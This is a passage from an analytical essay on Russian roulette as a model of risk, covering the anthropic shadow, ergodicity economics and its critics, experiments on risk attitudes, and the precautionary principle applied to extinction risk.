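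In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of striking during some past period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. So there is a 50 percent chance of no catastrophe, a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe with survivors and a 45 percent chance of extinction. Because extinction leaves no observers, observers would find a catastrophe in their past in only 5/55, or 9 percent, of the histories in which they exist. The true chance was 5.5 times as high, and this ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. They conclude that we should place no confidence in estimates from the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone. If that also holds for the revolver, ten clicks give the player no evidence about whether it is loaded.

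The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that observers who have survived will tend to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out. If each of n periods has a chance P of catastrophe, and people survive each catastrophe with probability Q, the chance of seeing exactly k catastrophes and surviving them all is

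C(n, k) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k catastrophes in n periods. If we know Q, the factor Qᵏ is the same for every possible value of P, so it drops out when we compare them. The value of P that fits best is k/n, the frequency in the record, just as it would be for tosses of a coin. The same expression appears in Ćirković and colleagues' own model of repeated disasters.

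Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that none of them has died of a heart attack. A second researcher who picks ten young people on the diet at random, and finds that all ten reach 100, has good evidence for it. A journalist who looks for a roulette survivor is like the first researcher. If thousands of people played with the same type of gun, he would find someone to interview whether or not the guns were loaded. The player is like the second researcher, because he was following one particular person, himself, from before the first pull. He was much more likely to be alive after ten pulls if his gun was empty.

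A philosopher who thinks that people may not treat their own existence as evidence would reject this last step. But before his first pull, the player could have worked out what to believe if he survived ten pulls, and the answer would have been 14 percent. Surviving them gives him no reason to change that answer. His next pull still carries a risk of about 2.3 percent.

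## Repeated play, ergodicity and the avoidance of ruin

### The cousin at the casino

In "The Logic of Risk Taking", a chapter of *Skin in the Game* (2018), Taleb retells the story with players who keep playing instead of stopping with their winnings. He lowers the prize to $1 million a pull, so a single pull has an expected return of $833,333, which looks attractive. But anyone who keeps playing eventually dies, and Taleb describes that player's expected return as "not computable".

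The same chapter compares two ways of gambling at a casino. In the first, a hundred people gamble on one day. If the 28th loses everything, the 29th is unaffected, and averaging the hundred results gives a fair estimate of the casino's edge. In the second, Taleb imagines a cousin who gambles on a hundred days in a row. If he loses everything on day 28, he cannot play on day 29. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, uses the same comparison to define two kinds of average. The ensemble average is taken over many players at one time, and the time average over one player's successive rounds.

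A process is ergodic if the average across many cases at one moment equals the average for a single case over the long run. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of gas in a chamber, where the average velocity of all the molecules at one moment equals that of one molecule over a long period. Ruin, a loss after which the player cannot go on playing, makes these averages differ. If a hundred people each pull the trigger once, about 83 survive, but one person who tries to pull it a hundred times has about a one in 83 million chance of surviving.

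However, the hundred people stop after one round, while the cousin keeps playing. If all of them came back for a hundred days, many would go broke too, and the average of their final fortunes would include those losses. It is a mistake to use an average over one round as a forecast for a hundred. The statistician William Briggs makes a similar objection in *Taleb's Curious Views On Probability*. Taleb had written that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses" and that this exposed a deep flaw in decision theory. Briggs answers that everybody knows a bankrupt gambler must stop, and that the possibility of ruin reveals no such flaw.

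### What repeated pulls are worth

The expected return of repeated play can in fact be computed once we say what death does to the money. Suppose the prize is the original $10 million a pull and the player's heirs keep whatever he has won. If he plays until he dies, he collects on average

5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + … = 5

prizes, or $50 million. At $1 million a pull, the figure is $5 million. One family in six gets nothing, because the player dies on the first pull.

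If death forfeits everything, a plan to pull n times and then stop is worth n × (5/6)ⁿ × $10 million on average.

| Planned pulls | Chance of surviving them all | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | $8.3 million |
| 2 | 69% | $13.9 million |
| 5 | 40% | $20.1 million |
| 6 | 33% | $20.1 million |
| 10 | 16% | $16.2 million |
| 25 | 1% | $2.6 million |
| 100 | 1 in 83 million | $12 |

Stopping after five pulls and stopping after six give the same average winnings, because a player who has won $50 million risks all of it on the sixth pull for a 5/6 chance of having $60 million, which also averages $50 million. Each pull after the sixth lowers the average. A plan never to stop is worth nothing, because the chance of surviving approaches zero as the pulls continue, although it never reaches zero after a finite number of pulls.

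So Taleb's "not computable" is wrong as arithmetic, but he is right that multiplying $833,333 by a hundred does not give the value of a hundred pulls. These averages also count only money and leave out that the player who makes $50 million for his heirs dies in every history.

### A coin that makes the average player rich

Taleb credits the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann with having "revolutionized decision theory" by separating the two averages. Peters (2019), in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, explains the idea with a coin toss. Heads adds 50 percent to a player's wealth and tails takes away 40 percent, so each toss multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 percent per toss. But a single player who tosses for long enough gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies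 his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two tosses, a loss of about 5 percent per toss.

The four possible sequences of two tosses turn $100 into $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, although three of the four sequences lose money. After 100 tosses the average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 heads has 52 cents. More than half of that average comes from the roughly one in 62,000 players who get at least 71 heads. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a version of this game to explain why a program that learns by trial and error to maximize its expected reward may choose a strategy that does badly in almost every run.

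The coin differs from the revolver because it has no absorbing barrier. A player's wealth never reaches zero, and a man with 52 cents can in principle recover his losses. He could also have bet less. Staking a quarter of his wealth on each toss would have multiplied it by 1.125 on heads and 0.9 on tails, for a long-run gain of about 0.6 percent a round. The Kelly criterion, a betting rule from 1956 that maximizes long-run growth, recommends this stake. The roulette player can't reduce his stake in the same way, because he risks his life each time he pulls the trigger.

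### Growth and the logarithm of zero

Peters recommends choosing whatever makes wealth grow fastest over time. When bets multiply wealth, the long-run growth rate is the average change in the logarithm of wealth per round. Maximizing this rate gives the same choices as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. For the coin, the average change is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2, or about −0.05, so someone following this rule would decline the bet.

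It also rejects any chance of losing everything. If a bet multiplies wealth by M with probability 1 − p and wipes it out with probability p, its growth rate is

(1 − p) × ln M + p × ln 0.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize can make up for p, however small. Peters and Gell-Mann, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), note that zero wealth is a special state when bets multiply wealth. If death counts as zero wealth, the rule forbids the tycoon's game whatever the prize. The rule is much stricter than Howard's model, in which a man would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death for $243.

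The growth rule's veto depends on the loss being exactly total. Suppose a man with $100,000 plays a non-lethal version of the game, in which five chambers pay $10 million and the sixth takes all or nearly all his money. Under the growth rule, he should refuse if the sixth chamber leaves him with nothing, but play if it leaves him with a thousandth of a cent. Few people would see much difference between these offers, so the rule is a poor guide to a single bet with a small chance of near-total loss.

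### Did economists assume ergodicity?

Peters goes further and says that economics rests on a "pernicious error", the assumption that wealth is ergodic. In his view, an expected value averages over copies of a person in parallel universes, and the person cannot collect his copies' winnings.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It describes a choice between probability distributions, which one person may make only once. That person weighs consequences that mostly won't happen, as people do every day, without supposing that they happen somewhere else. This seems right, and Taleb's original argument depends on it. In 2001 he asked readers to judge one pull of the trigger by six possible histories, only one of which the player would experience. If averaging over unrealized histories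 were an error, the player couldn't use the odds to decide about a single pull.

Doctor and colleagues also offer a counterexample to the growth rule. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides his wealth by 1,000 each round, so he certainly ends with less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power −200,000. B gives him a better than 99.9 percent chance of ending with $10 million, but its rare loss is so extreme that A has the higher growth rate. Almost anyone would choose B. The example is artificial, and B would almost certainly end in disaster over many thousands of rounds, but it shows that a rule designed for endless repetition can fail badly over three rounds.

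The economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, points out that a person with logarithmic utility would refuse Peters's bets anyway, so standard theory already has an explanation for refusing the coin. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on the problem of how much to invest in stocks. An expected-utility investor with a common type of utility function should hold a share of

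(μ − r) / (γσ²),

where μ is the expected return on stocks, r is the safe return, σ is the volatility of stocks and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. The growth rule gives the same formula with γ fixed at 1, the value for logarithmic utility. If stocks return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20 percent, the growth rule tells everyone to put 125 percent of their wealth into stocks, which means borrowing to invest. An investor with a γ of 3 would hold 42 percent.

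Toda calls Peters's program pseudoscience because it produces too few testable predictions. That is too harsh, since Toda describes the stock formula as a testable implication. His better criticism is that the program offers no way to solve ordinary problems such as how much to spend and save before retirement.

Peters (2020) replied to Doctor and colleagues in *Nature Physics*. He had already accepted in his 2019 article that his equations can look almost identical to those of expected utility theory. The disagreement is about the source of the utility curve, which economists usually treat as part of a person's character and Peters derives from the way wealth changes. If he is right, the same person should be more cautious when bets multiply his wealth than when they add or subtract fixed sums.

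### Testing the two theories on gamblers

Meder and colleagues tested this prediction on 18 people in Copenhagen. Each participant received about $155 on each of two days and learned how nine images changed that money. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed amounts, and on the other they multiplied it. Participants made 312 choices a day between pairs of images, each pair representing a fair coin toss. The researchers estimated each person's aversion to risk on a scale where 0 means caring only about the average amount of money and 1 means logarithmic utility. The growth rule predicts a rise from 0 on the additive day to 1 on the multiplicative day, and the average rise was 1.001.

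The raw choices support the theory less clearly. In the 25 choices a day where the two kinds of utility clearly favoured different options, people chose the logarithmic option 72 percent of the time when bets multiplied wealth, as predicted. When bets added fixed sums, the theory predicted that they would avoid it, but they chose it 49 percent of the time. Doctor and colleagues add that only ten of each day's 312 choices affected the payment, and participants learned the results at the end. The value of a choice was harder to work out on the multiplying day, and people tend to be more cautious when the odds are unclear.

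Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the test with 58 people and tried to remove these problems by showing participants their wealth after every choice and preregistering the analysis. All 58 became more cautious when bets multiplied wealth, and their estimated aversion to risk was closer to what the growth rule predicts than to what a fixed curve predicts. But people who were more cautious than others in one condition tended to be so in the other, with a correlation of 0.44, which suggests that character matters as well as circumstances.

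The result is good evidence that people don't apply one fixed utility curve to their wealth in every round of every game. It is weaker evidence against expected utility theory, which economists would apply to the final payment. That payment was capped at 5,000 kroner, about $730, and a cap may give even someone who cares only about average earnings a reason to avoid large swings. Peters co-wrote the study, so a replication by his critics would be valuable. Neither experiment tested ruin, because both kept participants' wealth within limits.

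*Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to game theory by treating a player's choice of strategy as a choice between gambles that each take a certain amount of time.

### Small risks over a lifetime

The case for avoiding ruin doesn't depend on who wins this dispute. Taleb advises against judging risks one at a time. A person who rides a motorcycle, smokes, flies his own propeller plane and joins the mafia may find each risk tolerable, but together they make an early death almost certain. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make a stronger argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. If taking a small risk of ruin once is reasonable, so is taking it again, and someone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined with probability 1.

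This is true if the risk stays the same and the exposures never end, though ruin may take centuries to become likely, as it does with one pull a year of the 1,000-chamber gun. It does not hold if the risk falls fast enough. If the first exposure has a one in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later exposure is half as dangerous as the one before, the chance of ever being ruined stays below one in 5,000.

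Taleb (2020) proposes a more useful measure for a single person, the reduction in life expectancy from repeating the exposure. Someone who would otherwise live another 50 years loses about six and a half weeks on average by taking a one-in-10,000 risk of death every year. Deciding whether the activity is worth that loss is a cost-benefit analysis that takes repetition into account, and many motorcyclists would presumably accept the loss.

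Taleb also says that every risk taker who survived understands the need to avoid ruin, and gives Warren Buffett and the bank Goldman Sachs as examples. But both are visible winners, and Taleb himself says Goldman once needed a bailout.

### When everyone holds the same gun

Every person dies eventually and others carry on, but humanity has no replacement, so Taleb ranks risks by how much would be lost, from one person up to the whole ecosystem. Taleb and colleagues base a version of the precautionary principle on this difference. Their version requires supporters of an action that might severely harm the public or the environment to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They say the principle should settle a decision only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which they argue can spread uncontrollably, but not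 to small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents they consider local.

They judge harm by how long it lasts as well as how severe it is. Because extinction is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small risk of extinction. A good safety record is weak evidence of safety, since surviving earlier pulls of a revolver with many chambers doesn't make the next one safe.

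One objection is that people accept small risks of death every day, for example by crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues answer that people look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's. The second point is convincing, but it means their principle doesn't apply to the player in the tycoon's game. They say an individual's willingness to "bet the farm" is generally a matter of personal preference. The player's bet is bad because the risk of death is large compared with what money can add to his life, even if his death isn't counted as an infinite loss.

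Refusing a technology can also be dangerous. Supporters of genetically modified crops say the crops could prevent famine. Taleb and colleagues call this argument "a deceitful strategy, no different from urging people to play Russian roulette" to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy and say that the corn the United States turns into ethanol could feed two thirds of a billion people. This is a good answer when a safer remedy exists, but it doesn't help when every option carries a risk of ruin. A system for deflecting asteroids might have catastrophic faults, but without one an asteroid could cause a mass extinction. Taleb and colleagues prefer removing the source of a threat to adding a new intervention, but removing an asteroid requires an intervention.

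Treating extinction as an infinite harm raises a deeper problem. If any positive probability of extinction rules out an action, it rules out every action, including doing nothing, because no probability is exactly zero. Taleb and colleagues consider the worry that scratching one's nose might end life on Earth through a chain of small effects, and reply that nature has survived trillions of small variations, so the risk is practically zero.

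That is good evidence that the risk is tiny. But even a trillion harmless trials would be consistent with a risk of about three in a trillion, and three trillionths of an infinite harm is still infinite. To ignore such a risk, they have to treat some probabilities as negligible, which their method of multiplying probability by harm doesn't allow.

Treating extinction as a very large but finite loss avoids the problem. If we counted only the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction would amount to 800,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-trillion chance to 0.008. Counting future generations would raise both figures, but the first risk would still be 100 million times worse than the second.
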